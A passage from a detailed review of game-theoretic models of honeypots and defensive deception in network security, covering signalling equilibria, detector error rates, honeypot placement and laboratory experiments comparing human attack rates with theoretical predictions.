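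The attacker gains too. At 35% honeypots, their average payoff rises from about 2.1 units to 3.0. Both sides can benefit because the attacker loses 22 units by attacking a honeypot and the defender gains only 5, so avoiding such an attack saves the attacker more than the defender gives up.

The attacker's ability to test helps a defender who has too few honeypots to deter anyone, but at 50% the effect reverses. The defender then has just enough honeypots to deter an attacker who cannot test. An attacker who can test finds enough production systems to make attacking worthwhile, and the defender's payoff falls from 0.5 to about −2.

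Pawlick and colleagues find the same pattern when they vary the detector's quality. When 10% of systems are honeypots, the defender does best against attackers with the most accurate of three detectors, because attackers with a poor detector ignore it and attack everything. At 40%, the defender does best against attackers with the least accurate one. They conclude that defenders should not always try to eliminate every clue, because clues can sometimes deter attackers.

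That advice needs two qualifications. The first is that the benefit comes from the test's errors, so it disappears if the test becomes accurate enough. In a network with 10% honeypots, the defender averages −8.5 units if attackers ignore their test and attack everything. If the test catches 90% of disguises and raises false alarms on 10% of undisguised machines, the defender averages about −8.0. With a perfect test, attackers attack every production system and no honeypots, and the defender averages −9.0, which is worse than if attackers had no test.

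The other qualification is that a defender who can choose how many honeypots to install would install just enough to make attackers give up. The defender's best payoff is then 0.59 units per machine if attackers cannot test, 0.48 if they have the weaker detector, and 0.33 if they have the stronger one. Leaving clues on purpose makes sense only for a defender who cannot afford enough honeypots to keep attackers away.

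### Aggressive and conservative detectors

A detector usually gives a yes or no by comparing a measurement with a cutoff. A lower cutoff catches more disguises but also raises more false alarms. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if β + α is more than 1 and conservative if the sum is less than 1. Both detectors discussed so far are aggressive.

A conservative detector of the same quality as the 90% and 30% one would catch 70% of disguises and raise false alarms on 10% of honest machines. The gap between the two rates is 60 points in both cases. The five ranges have the same limits, and inside the middle range attackers again attack 75% of production systems and 25% of honeypots. Only the defender's behaviour differs:

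| At 28% honeypots | Aggressive (90%, 30%) | Conservative (70%, 10%) |
|---|---|---|
| Honeypots left looking idle | 47% | 53% |
| Production systems made to look idle | 9% | 91% |
| Machines that look like what they are | 79% | 21% |

The defender wants the attacker to guess wrong about every machine. An attacker who follows the aggressive detector is wrong about 30% of honest machines and 10% of disguised ones, so honesty works better for the defender. With the conservative detector the rates are reversed, so disguise works better. In equilibrium the attacker offsets this advantage by sometimes ignoring the detector result the defender is counting on.

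Pawlick and colleagues prove that when G equals L and the equilibrium is unique, at least half the machines are honest under an aggressive detector and at most half under a conservative one. Pawlick and Zhu (2017) reported in an earlier summary, in *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security*, that evidence "forces majority-truthful behavior" in some ranges of the prior. The cases they describe all have aggressive detectors, and the opposite is true for conservative ones.

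In economics, Min and Ederer (2025) find something similar in *Bayesian Persuasion with Lie Detection*. They study a sender who always wants the same action from the receiver, like a politician who wants voters to support a war whether or not it is a good idea. The sender can commit in advance to how often it will lie, and in the main model, the detector never raises a false alarm. As the detector improves, the sender lies more overall. Up to a point, the extra lies cancel the improvement, and neither side's payoff changes.

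Better detection also encourages lying in the honeypot game if α is zero. With G equal to L, the share of honest machines in the middle range is (1 − β)/(2 − β), which falls from a third when β is 0.5 to 9% when β is 0.9. The two models differ in what the sender wants and whether it can commit, so their agreement suggests that better detection encourages lying because there are no false alarms.

Min and Ederer also lend some support to the idea that deceivers can gain from detection. Their sender never gains from it when its commitment is fully binding. When both its commitment and the detector are weak, better detection helps both sides, because the sender can tell an obvious lie and hope that exposing it will reveal a truth the sender wants known. The honeypot defender also makes no binding commitments, though it gains for a different reason.

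For a given gap between β and α, the attacker does best when the two error rates are equal. With β at 80% and α at 20%, attackers attack 80% of production systems and 20% of honeypots, instead of 75% and 25%. Attackers who tune their tests well should therefore end up near the line between aggressive and conservative, where a tiny change in the detector makes the defender switch from mostly honest to mostly dishonest. The attack rates barely change when that happens, so they are a safer prediction than how the machines will look.

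### What the test detects

All of this assumes that the detector reacts to disguise. Pawlick and Zhu's example is a timing measurement that tends to be longer on virtual machines, which often host honeypots. They assume it would expose a production system disguised as a honeypot just as well as a honeypot disguised as a production system. But such a measurement depends on what the machine is, however busy or idle it looks. Min and Ederer treat detecting disguise and detecting what a machine is as separate technologies, which they call lie detection and state detection.

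Suppose a test gives a suspicious result on 90% of honeypots and 30% of production systems, regardless of how the machine is disguised. When h is between 19% and 83%, the attacker attacks only the machines that test clean, which are 70% of production systems and 10% of honeypots. Pooling is still an equilibrium because appearance no longer affects the outcome, and neither side needs to randomize.

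The numbers are the same if workload alone determines how production systems look, as in *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games*. In the extreme case, production systems always look busy, so any idle-looking machine must be a honeypot and nobody attacks it. The defender does better by making every honeypot look busy, and the attacker again attacks 70% of production systems and 10% of honeypots.

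In either case, more than 83% of the systems must be honeypots to stop attacks, or 478 for every 100 production systems. The lower figure of 205 applies only if the defender can make real systems look idle and this disguise works against the attacker's test. The higher figure is probably more accurate for a server that hundreds of people use every day.

### Do both sides know how good the test is?

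Pawlick and Zhu state in a footnote that β and α are common knowledge, so the defender knows how well the attacker can detect honeypots. Min and Ederer make the same assumption about their lie detector. This is a strong assumption, because a defender can run a published test on its own machines and count the alarms but does not know which test a particular intruder will use. Intruders can measure their own test's error rates only on machines whose type they already know.

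An attacker who believes that β is 0.9 and α is 0.3, when the true rates are 0.8 and 0.5, overrates their test and takes 83% of alarms seriously. A defender who knows the true rates should then leave every machine undisguised. False alarms alone will lead the attacker to attack 42% of honeypots and only 58% of production systems, instead of the 38% and 62% that the model predicts for the true rates. At 35% honeypots, the attacker averages about 2.5 units per machine, which is less than the 3.0 they would earn if they knew the true rates but more than the 2.1 they would earn with no test.

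A mistake by the defender can change the attack rates more. Suppose that 28% of the machines are honeypots and the defender mixes its disguises to suit a detector with rates of 0.9 and 0.3, but the attacker has the weaker one. If the attacker has learned from experience how honeypots on this network tend to look, the alarms are too unreliable to follow. The attacker then does best to attack every machine that looks busy and none that looks idle, which means attacking 91% of production systems and 53% of honeypots instead of 75% and 25%.

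Zhang and colleagues relax the assumption in a related model, where the hidden fact can take any value on a scale, lying lowers the sender's payoff, and only the receiver knows the true-positive rates. But the equilibrium condition still requires the sender to choose its best strategy given the distribution of the evidence, which it could not work out without those rates. The model therefore doesn't settle what a defender should do when it has to guess those rates.

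An attacker's uncertainty about the test adds to their uncertainty about h. When the detector is aggressive, the attack rates depend on the ratio of β to α. A ratio of 3 gives attack rates of 75% and 25%, while a ratio of 1.6 gives 62% and 38%. An experimenter can tell participants α and β and then check whether they attack as often as the formulas predict. For real intruders, some of whom may not test machines at all, a researcher would have to estimate α and β along with h, G and L.

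## What if the attacker can choose among many machines, or come back?

In the games described so far, the attacker meets one machine and decides once. An intruder inside a real network usually sees many machines that differ in value and can look at them again the next day.

A choice of machines lowers the risk an attacker should accept on any one of them. In the basic game, withdrawing pays nothing. If withdrawing instead lets the attacker move on to a machine worth V on average, attacking the first machine is better only when

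h < (G − V) / (G + L).

With G at 15, L at 22 and an alternative worth V = 5 units, the threshold prior falls from 0.41 to 0.27. V depends on where the defender has put its honeypots, so the machines have to be analysed together.

### The honeypot selection game

Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012), in *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks*, study a defender who decides how valuable each honeypot should look. Every production system has a randomly drawn importance value, which might be 4 for a customer database and 1 for an ordinary desktop computer. The defender sees these values, then adds a fixed number of honeypots and chooses the value each one displays. The attacker sees all the displayed values in no particular order and attacks one machine. If it is a production system, the attacker gains its value and the defender loses the same amount. If it is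 a honeypot, the attacker gains nothing.

In the notation used so far, G differs from machine to machine and L is zero. An attacker with nothing to lose always attacks something, so the game predicts how the attacker spreads attacks over the machines, but not whether honeypots deter attacks. The attacker knows how many honeypots there are and how likely each combination of real values is. Píbil and colleagues call it a worst-case assumption that the attacker knows the number of honeypots.

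Their example has production systems worth 4 and 3 and one honeypot. If the honeypot displays a value of 5, a naive attacker attacks it, while a more careful one may think it too good to be true and attack the system worth 4.

Suppose first that the attacker knows the real values are 4 and 3. A machine displaying 5 is then obviously the honeypot, so the defender does better to copy the 4. The attacker sees 4, 4 and 3. Attacking one of the 4s is worth only 2 on average, so the attacker attacks the 3. The honeypot reduces the defender's loss from 4 to 3 even though nobody attacks it.

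Now suppose the attacker is less well informed and knows only that the network has two production systems out of a possible three, worth 5, 4 and 3, with each pair equally likely. The defender could always display the missing value, so that every network shows 5, 4 and 3. Each machine would then be the honeypot a third of the time, and the attacker would take the 5 and average 3.33. Always copying the more valuable system also gives the attacker 3.33. The defender does best with a mixture:

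| Real values | What the honeypot displays |
|---|---|
| 4 and 3 | always 5 |
| 5 and 3 | 4 in 74% of cases, otherwise 5 |
| 5 and 4 | 3 in 30% of cases, otherwise 5 |

An attacker who sees values of 5, 4 and 3 should believe that the 5 is the honeypot with probability 0.49, the 4 with probability 0.36 and the 3 with probability 0.15, so attacking any of them is worth 2.55 on average. In equilibrium the attacker takes the 5 about 52% of the time, the 4 about 35% and the 3 about 13%. If two machines display the same value, the attacker takes the third, which must be real. Over all networks, the attacker averages 2.93, compared with 4.67 if there were no honeypot, and hits the honeypot in about 27% of attacks. An attacker choosing at random would hit it 33% of the time.

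The attacker is more suspicious of machines that look more valuable, but not suspicious enough to avoid the one that looks most valuable. Unlike in the basic game, the attacker can still learn something from a machine's appearance, because the defender cannot change how its production systems look.

An attacker who knows the number of honeypots but none of the other probabilities can guarantee a minimum average gain by choosing a machine at random. If three machines display values of 5, 4 and 3 and one is a honeypot, the worst case is that the 5 is fake, and the attacker then gains an average of (4 + 3)/3, or 2.33. Píbil and colleagues prove that a rational attacker never attacks a machine displaying less than this kind of guaranteed amount, so a honeypot that looks less valuable than that is wasted.

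### Probing before choosing

In a second version of the game, the attacker can probe a limited number of times before attacking. Píbil and colleagues use a probe that identifies 70% of honeypots correctly and mistakes 10% of production systems for honeypots. As with the timing test discussed earlier, the result depends on whether the machine is a honeypot, regardless of the value it displays.

Suppose the attacker in the example sees 5, 4 and 3 and probes the 5. If the result is "real", the probability that the 5 is a honeypot drops from 0.49 to 0.24, and attacking it is worth 3.79. If the result is "honeypot", the probability rises to 0.87. The attacker knows there is only one honeypot, so the other two machines are now more likely to be real. The probability that the 4 is a honeypot falls from 0.36 to 0.09, and attacking it is worth 3.63. If the defender does not adapt, a single probe raises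 the attacker's average payoff from 2.55 to 3.73.

A bad test result can make an attacker leave if there is only one machine, but if there are several, the attacker attacks another one instead. An experimenter who counted only the attacks on the probed machine would therefore overstate how much the result deterred the attacker.

Píbil and colleagues solved the game numerically for five production systems, values from 1 to 4, and up to five honeypots. A defender who gave every honeypot the highest value gained almost nothing from adding more than one. A defender who played the equilibrium mixture kept gaining as the number of honeypots grew, and rarely gave a honeypot a value of 1. When the attacker had three probes, the defender displayed the highest value more often.

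In the game without probes, an attacker who always chose the machine with the highest displayed value did as well against the equilibrium defender as one playing optimally. A participant who always chooses that machine may therefore be either naive or playing optimally, which makes the game hard to test. The experimenter could distinguish the two by displaying the highest value on too many honeypots and seeing whether the participant switches to other machines.

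The calculation grows exponentially with the number of machines, which limited the exact solutions to small networks.

### When an attack takes several steps

*Game-theoretic Foundations for the Strategic Use of Honeypots in Network Security* (Kiekintveld, Lisy and Pibil, 2015) presents both versions of the selection game and a third model based on attack graphs. An attack graph shows the possible routes to a target. Each step, such as exploiting a flaw in a web server, has preconditions, a cost, and a probability of success.

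*Case Studies of Network Defense with Attack Graph Games* (Durkota, Lisý and colleagues, 2016) applies this approach to a simplified model of a television company's network, which the Swedish Defence Research Agency used in a 2012 exercise. The target is a studio computer worth 1,000 units to both sides. Each step costs the attacker 5 to 10 units and succeeds about 70% of the time on average. If the attacker touches a honeypot, the defender stops the attack and the attacker loses 200 units. A honeypot imitating the studio computer costs the defender 130 units, and one imitating any other machine costs 30.

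The attacker knows the core of the network but is unsure which other machines are real. With two honeypots, the defender should copy the studio computer twice, despite the price. With three honeypots, the attacker has 35 possible networks to consider, and the solution is stranger. One of the uncertain machines, called adtv, is an attractive way in. The network contains a real adtv, and the defender adds a copy with probability 0.75. An attacker who sees two adtvs attacks one of them, accepting a 50% chance that it is the copy. Otherwise, the attacker sees only the real adtv and attacks another machine instead.

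Defenders of networks without an adtv would often add a fake one, so a lone adtv is a honeypot with probability 0.65, and the attacker avoids it. Honeypots that the defender of this network has not installed therefore still give it some protection.

The same machine can therefore be attacked when it has a visible duplicate but not when it stands alone. This prediction assumes a well-informed attacker, who knows the odds of every possible network, the maximum number of honeypots, and what the defender would have done in each case. An attacker who considered only the visible machines would probably prefer the single adtv.

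Durkota and colleagues also ran a survey, framed as a competition, to compare the optimal strategy with people's choices in a much smaller network. The 45 respondents were attendees at a malware seminar, members of a university research group, and employees of security companies. About 15% of the defence strategies were close to the optimal one. Another 26% protected each possible network separately, without exploiting the attacker's uncertainty about which network they were facing.

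The table below gives the defender's average payoff for several ways of placing honeypots. The worst-case attacker responds as well as possible to each. The average respondent is a single strategy that averages the respondents' choices.

| Honeypot placement | Against a worst-case attacker | Against the average respondent |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal strategy | −207 | −189 |
| Average respondent's strategy | −262 | −164 |
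| Random placement | −317 | −162 |
| Best response to the average respondent | −302 | −111 |

The optimal strategy loses least against a worst-case attacker, but the average respondent's strategy does better against an average respondent's attacks. Durkota and colleagues conclude that people defended effectively against other people. But random placement did just as well, so the respondents probably succeeded more because the attacks were weak than because they defended well. Durkota and colleagues suggest starting with the respondents' strategy and switching to the optimal one as attackers adapt.

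### How a belief moves over several observations

When an attacker can come back, each new observation updates the belief left by the previous one. The probe in the selection game is seven times as likely to flag a honeypot as a production system, so a "honeypot" result multiplies the attacker's odds that the machine is a honeypot by 7. A "real" result is three times as likely on a production system as on a honeypot, so it divides those odds by 3.

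Suppose a machine has an h of 0.3, the attacker's threshold is 0.41, and three probes give the results honeypot, real and real.

| Observation | Odds of a honeypot | Probability | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| before probing | 0.43 | 0.30 | attack |
| "honeypot" | 3.00 | 0.75 | withdraw |
| "real" | 1.00 | 0.50 | withdraw |
| "real" | 0.33 | 0.25 | attack |

The order of the results does not change the attacker's final belief, but it does affect what the attacker does before reaching it. An attacker who left after the first result and never returned would miss an attack that three results together justify. A researcher who records one decision per attacker would therefore measure a different rate from one who records a decision after every result.

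The calculation holds only if the errors are independent, as Píbil and colleagues assume. But repeating a test on the same machine would often repeat the error. For example, a production system that looks like a honeypot because of an unusual configuration will probably look like one each time the attacker tests it.

### Why a defender might be honest at first

A defender who expects to meet the same attacker repeatedly has a reputation to consider. Suppose an attacker examines five machines in turn and learns after each one whether it was disguised. The attacker initially thinks there is a 20% chance that the defender never disguises machines and an 80% chance that the defender disguises half of them. Each undisguised machine then doubles the odds that the defender never disguises any. After four undisguised machines in a row, the probability has risen from 20% to 80%.

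If the fifth machine is the important one, a deceptive defender who was honest about the first four can disguise it with a good chance of being believed. The trick works once, because an attacker who discovers a single lie will put the probability that the defender is honest at zero. Attackers will also attack production systems that openly look like what they are, so the early machines should be ones the defender can tolerate losing.

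Attackers can reason about this too. If they expected every deceptive defender to start honestly, they would learn nothing from seeing four honest machines, and the probability would stay at 20%. Early honesty therefore increases an attacker's trust only if some deceptive defenders lie early.

Ettinger and Jehiel (2016), in *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, had people play a game with this structure outside any computer setting. A sender reported a fact in each of twenty periods, one of which counted more than the others, and the receiver learned after each period whether the report was true. Some senders were machines that always told the truth. The others were people, who gained when receivers made wrong decisions. The human senders told the truth until the key period and then lied much more often than equilibrium theory predicts.

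The attack rate on a machine would then depend on the defender's record as well as on h. *When to Deceive* (2025) extends this to the timing of deception. The defender decides when to use deceptions that cost money and may wear out, while the attacker does not know whether a deception is active and updates its belief by Bayes' rule at each stage.

### An intruder who may already have been noticed

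Horák, Zhu and Bošanský modeled repeated contact as a game in which an intruder already inside the network does not know whether the defender has noticed. According to a survey by Pawlick and colleagues, the defender does best to leave the intruder in place and watch them if they are confident of being undetected, but to eject them if they are suspicious.

The model is a partially observable stochastic game. The network's state includes how far the intruder has got and whether the defender has detected them. Both players act, the state changes with known probabilities, and the process repeats. The defender sees the state, but the intruder has only a belief about it, which changes with every observation. A strategy must specify what to do at each possible belief, taking into account how the current action will affect later beliefs.

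The defender's policy affects that belief. Suppose an intruder thinks there is a 30% chance that they have been detected, and knows that this defender has a 50% chance of ejecting a detected intruder each day. Ignoring new detections, each day without ejection halves the odds that the intruder has been detected, so the probability falls to 18%, then 10%, then 5%. If the defender never ejected anyone, the probability would stay at 30%, because a day without ejection would be equally likely either way. Ejecting some intruders therefore makes the others, who are the ones worth watching, more confident that they have not been detected.

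Two attackers with the same h, G and L behave identically in the basic game, but in this one they may behave differently if one has had three quiet days and the other has just arrived. The model predicts how long an intruder stays and what they do meanwhile. The intruder still needs to know a great deal, including how often the defender detects intruders and how it treats those it has detected.

The games are hard to solve for networks of a realistic size. Horák, Bošanský and colleagues (2019) explain in *Compact Representation of Value Function in Partially Observable Stochastic Games* that a belief needs a probability for every state, and that security problems often have exponentially many states. If any of 20 machines could be a honeypot, there are more than a million combinations. Horák and colleagues therefore represent the problem more compactly. Nguemkam, Anwar and colleagues (2024)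 were still working on the same difficulty in *Optimal Honeypot Allocation Using Core Attack Graph in Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, which proposes a method for placing honeypots in larger networks.

### Asking whether a machine is real

In another group of games, the attacker can question the defender directly. The survey *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception* (2021) describes one in which the attacker can ask in every round whether a given device is real or fake, and the defender is penalized for lying. On a network, the question might be a scan and the answer whatever the machine sends back.

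The equilibrium depends on how much a lie reduces the defender's payoff. Suppose the reduction is 7 units in the basic game, where disguising a production system gains the defender up to 11 units but disguising a honeypot gains at most 5. The defender then never lies about honeypots, so the answer "real" is always true and the attacker attacks whenever it gets that answer. The defender sometimes calls a production system a honeypot, just often enough that attacking and not attacking have the same expected payoff for the attacker after the answer "honeypot". In equilibrium, the attacker attacks after 36% of those answers.

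| Share of honeypots | Attack rate if lies are free | Attack rate if a lie costs 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 84% |
| 20% | 100% | 69% |
| 30% | 100% | 53% |
| 40% | 100% | 37% |
| 50% | 0% | 0% |

A moderate cost of lying therefore produces a steady decline in attacks below the threshold, followed by a smaller drop at it.

If the attacker can ask about a machine twice and the defender loses something with each lie, lying both times about a production system loses the defender 14 units and can save at most 11. The defender therefore tells the truth, and the attacker attacks every production system and no honeypots. With 30% honeypots, the attack rate rises from 53% with one question to 70% with two. This assumes that the attacker loses nothing by asking, but on a real network each extra scan may give the attacker away.

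Bilinski, Ferguson-Walter and colleagues (2019) study a game of this sort over many rounds in *You only Lie Twice*. They derive formulas for both players' optimal strategies in one version of the game, and use simulation to explore what an attacker might do at points they call noncritical. To use such formulas, an attacker has to know how much a lie reduces the defender's payoff, which an intruder would find hard to estimate.

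### Can players learn the equilibrium?

All these predictions describe players who have already worked out each other's strategies. *Optimal Honeypot Ratio and Convergent Fictitious-Play Learning in Signaling Games* examines whether players could learn those strategies from experience. It uses the model in which only honeypots choose how busy they look, and attacks fall in two steps as the share of honeypots rises.

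In the paper's example, the defender gains information worth 100 units when an attacker hits a busy-looking honeypot and 10 when the honeypot looks idle. The defender spends 5 units to run any honeypot and 80 to make one look busy. An attack on a production system loses the defender 40 units if the system is busy and 20 if it is idle. The attacker spends 10 units on each attack.

If half of the production systems are busy, attackers change their behavior when honeypots reach 12% of the network and again at 28%. Below 12%, they attack everything. Between 12% and 28%, they attack 90% of busy-looking machines and all idle-looking ones. Above 28%, they attack 80% of busy-looking machines and no idle-looking ones, which cuts the attack rate across the whole network from about 95% to 37%.

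The defender keeps the attacker undecided by making only some of the honeypots look busy. Attacking a busy-looking machine breaks even when there is a 21% chance that it is a honeypot. If 28% of all machines are honeypots, the defender reaches that 21% by making about 35% of the honeypots look busy. With more honeypots, it would make a smaller share of them look busy.

The best share of honeypots in this example is just above the second step. The defender then loses about 17.9 units per production system, including the cost of the honeypots, compared with 30 with no honeypots. The paper recommends moving to just below the first step when more than 79% of production systems are busy, but its payoffs do not support this. With 85% busy, the defender loses 33.5 units just below the first step and 28.7 just above the second. The 79% figure comes from a general formula for the first step that leaves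 out two terms. With those terms restored, just above the second step is better at any level of activity.

To study learning, the paper uses fictitious play, a standard model in which each player assumes the other will keep acting with the same frequencies as in the past and chooses the best reply. The defender counts how often attackers have hit busy-looking and idle-looking machines. The attacker counts how many machines have looked busy and works out from this how often honeypots look busy. For example, if 29% of machines are honeypots, half of the production systems are busy, and 45.7% of all machines look busy, then about 35% of the honeypots must look busy.

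To make that inference, the attacker must know both the share of honeypots and how busy the production systems are. An attacker who believed that only 10% of the machines were honeypots would conclude from the same count that just 7% of the honeypots looked busy, and would attack everything.

With this knowledge, the players do reach the equilibrium. The proof covers shares of honeypots close to the best share but not exactly on a step, and it excludes one level of production activity, which is 25% in the example. The long-run frequency of each action settles, although in any one round both players make a definite choice based on their counts so far.

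Play can take a long time to settle at the equilibrium. In a simulation of 100,000 rounds, the attack frequencies took about 10,000 rounds to settle near 80% and zero. In a second simulation, where the equilibrium was to attack everything, play settled within a few rounds. Someone playing a few dozen rounds in a laboratory could therefore learn to attack everything when that is the right choice, but would have little chance of learning to attack busy-looking machines 80% of the time.

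## Do people in laboratory games attack as often as the equilibrium predicts?

Researchers have tested most deception games only in simulation, according to *Game-Theoretic and Machine Learning-based Approaches for Defensive Deception*. A few teams have had people play the attacker with fixed odds and payoffs, so the teams can use theory to predict an attack rate before anyone plays. Most participants are online workers, who need no knowledge of computer security because the machines are just buttons on a screen.

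### Raising the share of honeypots

One experiment directly varies h, the proportion of honeypots. Katakwar, Uttrani and colleagues first reported it in *Influence of different honeypot proportions on adversarial decisions in a deception game* (2022), and Katakwar, Aggarwal and Dutt give the details in *Modeling the Effects of Different Honeypot Proportions in a Deception-Based Security Game* (2023). They recruited 60 online workers and split them into three groups of 20. Everyone faced a network of 20 web servers for 29 rounds. Honeypots made up 25% of the servers for one group, 50% for another and 75% for the last.

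In each round, participants could probe some of the servers and then attack one server or none. An attack gained 10 points on a real server and lost 10 on a honeypot. G and L are therefore equal, so the threshold prior is 0.5. The network answered each probe with "regular" or "honeypot", but in 14 of the 29 rounds all its answers were false, so a single answer gave almost no information.

The predictions below are for an attacker who knows the share of honeypots and learns nothing from probing. The points are per-round averages from the attack stage.

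| Share of honeypots | Predicted attack rate | Observed attack rate | Points per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 100% | 98% | 4.4 |
| 50% | any rate | 89% | 0.1 |
| 75% | 0% | 79% | −4.3 |

The predicted sudden drop did not appear. The attack rate fell by 19 percentage points between the 25% group and the 75% group, whereas theory predicts a fall of 100. That 19-point fall is statistically significant, but the changes from 25% to 50% and from 50% to 75% are not. People attacked less as honeypots became more common, but still far more often than the payoffs justified. Participants in the 75% group lost 4.3 points per round, which they could have avoided by never attacking.

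Even in the 75% group, a very careful participant could have made money. The answers in a round were either all true or all false. If most answers were "regular" when three quarters of the servers were honeypots, the answers had to be false, and the servers labelled "honeypot" were the real ones. Nobody seems to have exploited this on any scale, because 77% of the group's attacks hit honeypots, slightly more than the 75% expected from random choice. Zero attacks is therefore a fair prediction given what these participants knew, provided they had worked out roughly how common honeypots were. Those who did not know at the start could have learned it from their losses.

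Participants had little reason to care about those losses, though. Each received about $0.70 whatever the score, and the three top scorers entered a draw for a voucher worth about $7. A prize for top scorers encourages gambling, because a terrible score earns the same payment as a mediocre one and a participant who never attacks scores nothing in the attack stages.

The experiment also cannot show whether individuals stop attacking once the share of honeypots reaches some threshold, because each person saw only one share. An attack rate of 79% could come from 20 people who each attacked in most rounds, or from 16 who always attacked and four who never did. Katakwar and colleagues report averages over all 29 rounds, so their results don't show whether people withdrew more often as their losses mounted.

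### The same share in networks of different sizes

In an earlier experiment with the same game and pay, Katakwar, Aggarwal and colleagues (2020) kept the share of honeypots at 50% and gave 60 online workers networks of two, six or twelve servers (*Influence of Network Size on Adversarial Decisions in a Deception Game*). The attack rates were 48%, 94% and 97%, respectively.

Since h was exactly at the threshold, the basic game allows any of these attack rates. But h, G and L stayed the same when the network grew from two servers to six, so the game doesn't explain why the rate doubled. With 20 servers and the same share of honeypots, the later experiment found a rate of 89%. Network size therefore affected the attack rate more in these games than tripling the share of honeypots did.

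Katakwar and colleagues attribute the difference to memory, because people can keep track of two servers more easily than twelve. The number of options may also have contributed. Participants could attack any one server or decline, so someone choosing at random would attack 67% of the time with two servers and 92% with twelve. Random choice doesn't fully explain the results, because people attacked less than that with two servers and more with twelve, but it suggests that some participants were not weighing the odds at all.

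The researchers advise breaking large networks into small ones that each contain honeypots, but a game with two buttons seems like weak evidence for that advice.

### Finding the best machine to attack

When machines differ in value, theory also predicts which one an attacker will choose. Gutierrez, Černý and colleagues, in *Evaluating Models of Human Adversarial Behavior Against Defense Algorithms*, tested this with 304 online workers. Each participant saw five machines with their gains and losses, and in each of 50 rounds either attacked one or passed. The defender had a fixed budget for turning machines into honeypots.

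For 100 of the participants, the defender drew its honeypots at random from a fixed set of combinations. Participants did not know the odds, which were as follows:

| Machine | G | L | Chance of a honeypot | Threshold prior | Average value of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 5 | 30% | 67% | 5.5 |
| 2 | 20 | 20 | 65% | 50% | −6.1 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 44% | 60% | 3.9 |
| 4 | 15 | 5 | 30% | 75% | 8.9 |
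| 5 | 20 | 15 | 60% | 57% | −1.1 |

The best reply is to attack machine 4 every time, which earns 447 points on average over the whole game. Participants averaged 248. Choosing a machine at random would have earned about 112, so people learned something about the odds but left almost half of the available points behind. (Gutierrez and colleagues call the defender's mixture an equilibrium, but with these payoffs a defender who expected attacks on machine 4 would always protect it. The 447 points are what the best reply earns against a defender who never adjusts.)

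How much people improved with practice depended on the defender. When the defender always put its honeypots on machines 2 and 5, participants found the safe machines within a few rounds and averaged 612 points out of a possible 750. Against the fixed random mixture, they gradually switched machines less often but took longer to settle. Against a defender that learned from earlier rounds, they kept switching and averaged 173 points, though the learning defender did not outperform the fixed mixture until about round 20. Participants earned $1 plus a bonus of up to $3.25 based on their points, so unlike those in Katakwar's games, they all had some money at stake.

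### A warning that may be a bluff

The largest set of results comes from the insider attack game, which Cranford, Aggarwal, Gonzalez, Tambe, Lebiere and others have used in several experiments. The player is an employee who wants to steal data from company computers that a security analyst may be monitoring. The game has no honeypot, but the decision is the same, with h as the chance that a computer is monitored. Attacking an unmonitored computer gains G, attacking a monitored one loses L, and withdrawing scores zero.

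Two analysts monitor six computers. The player picks a computer after seeing its G, L and h, may then get a warning that an analyst is monitoring it, and decides whether to continue. The warning always appears if the computer is monitored, but it sometimes appears when it isn't. Cooney, Wang and colleagues give the example of a road sign announcing speed checks, which may slow drivers down.

The experiments test a rule for how often to bluff, which Xu and others devised in 2015. Let b be the probability of a warning on an unmonitored computer. The rule raises b until attacking after a warning is worth nothing on average:

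h × L = (1 − h) × b × G,

which gives

b = hL / ((1 − h)G).

For one of the computers in the game, G and L are both 5 points and h is 0.36, so the formula gives b = 0.56. In 100 visits, the player sees 36 true warnings, 36 bluffs and 28 screens with no warning. After a warning, the computer is monitored with probability 0.5, which is the threshold prior for these payoffs. If bluffs were any more frequent, attacking after a warning would be profitable and nobody would heed the warning.

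Without warnings, a rational attacker attacks this computer every time, because an attack earns 1.4 points on average. If warnings are always honest, the attacker continues only in the 64 visits without one. If the defender also bluffs, the attacker continues in only 28. Averaged over all the computers in the game, the attack rate is 100% without warnings, 67% with honest warnings and 33% with bluffs. Bluffing therefore cuts attacks to about half the rate under honest warnings, without adding analysts.

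Like the sender in Min and Ederer's work on lie detection, this defender must commit to a bluffing rate before the attacker moves. Game theorists call the solution to such a leader-and-follower game a Stackelberg equilibrium.

### Predicted and observed attack rates

In *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Cyber Deception*, Cranford, Gonzalez and colleagues (2021) analysed how 290 online workers played. Each worker made 100 decisions, in four rounds of 25. One group never saw warnings, a second saw them at the rate the formula gives, and a third also saw, with each warning, how often warnings on that computer were bluffs.

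| Group | Participants | Predicted attack rate | Observed attack rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No warnings | 96 | 100% | 98% |
| Warnings, some of them bluffs | 98 | 33% | 79% |
| Same, with the rate of bluffing shown | 96 | 33% | 81% |

People attack almost exactly as often as the equilibrium predicts when attacking is plainly worthwhile, but far more often than it predicts when they should sometimes hold back. Theory predicts no attacks after a warning, but people attacked almost three quarters of the time. They could not tell bluffs from true warnings, since they attacked at nearly the same rate after both. The warnings still reduced attacks on unmonitored computers to about 80%, though theory predicted a reduction to 50%.

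People even attacked more often than a rational attacker would if every warning were true. Because no group saw only true warnings, the experiment does not show whether bluffing protected the computers better than honest warnings would have.

Individual attack rates varied widely around the averages. Almost half of those who saw warnings attacked more than 95% of the time, while a few attacked only about 20% of the time. This looks more like people with different habits than identical players randomizing.

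The formula makes attacking and withdrawing after a warning equally good, and the prediction of zero attacks depends on a convention that attackers settle ties in the defender's favour. An attacker who ignored every warning would earn just as much on average as one who heeded them all, so the 33% figure alone doesn't show that these players were irrational. Total points did not differ between the groups, so participants lost nothing by attacking after a warning.

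In theory the defender can fix this by bluffing slightly less. With 35 bluffs per 100 visits instead of 36, attacking after a warning loses the attacker an average of 0.07 points, so a rational attacker should always withdraw. At the experiment's rate of two cents per point, that is about a seventh of a cent. It is hard to believe that such a small change would have brought the attack rate down from 79% to near the prediction. The high attack rate reflects a weakness of the scheme as much as of the players, because the scheme depends on attackers responding to differences that people can barely notice.

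The honeypot-share experiment is much smaller, but it is stronger evidence against the equilibrium in this respect. Participants in its 75% group lost an average of about 5 points per attack, so their attacks can't be explained by equal expected payoffs from attacking and not attacking.

### Stakes and practice in the insider attack game

Participants received $1 plus two cents for each point, up to a bonus of $4.50. Players with a negative total still kept the dollar, so early losses cost them nothing. This might explain why people attacked so often from the first trial.

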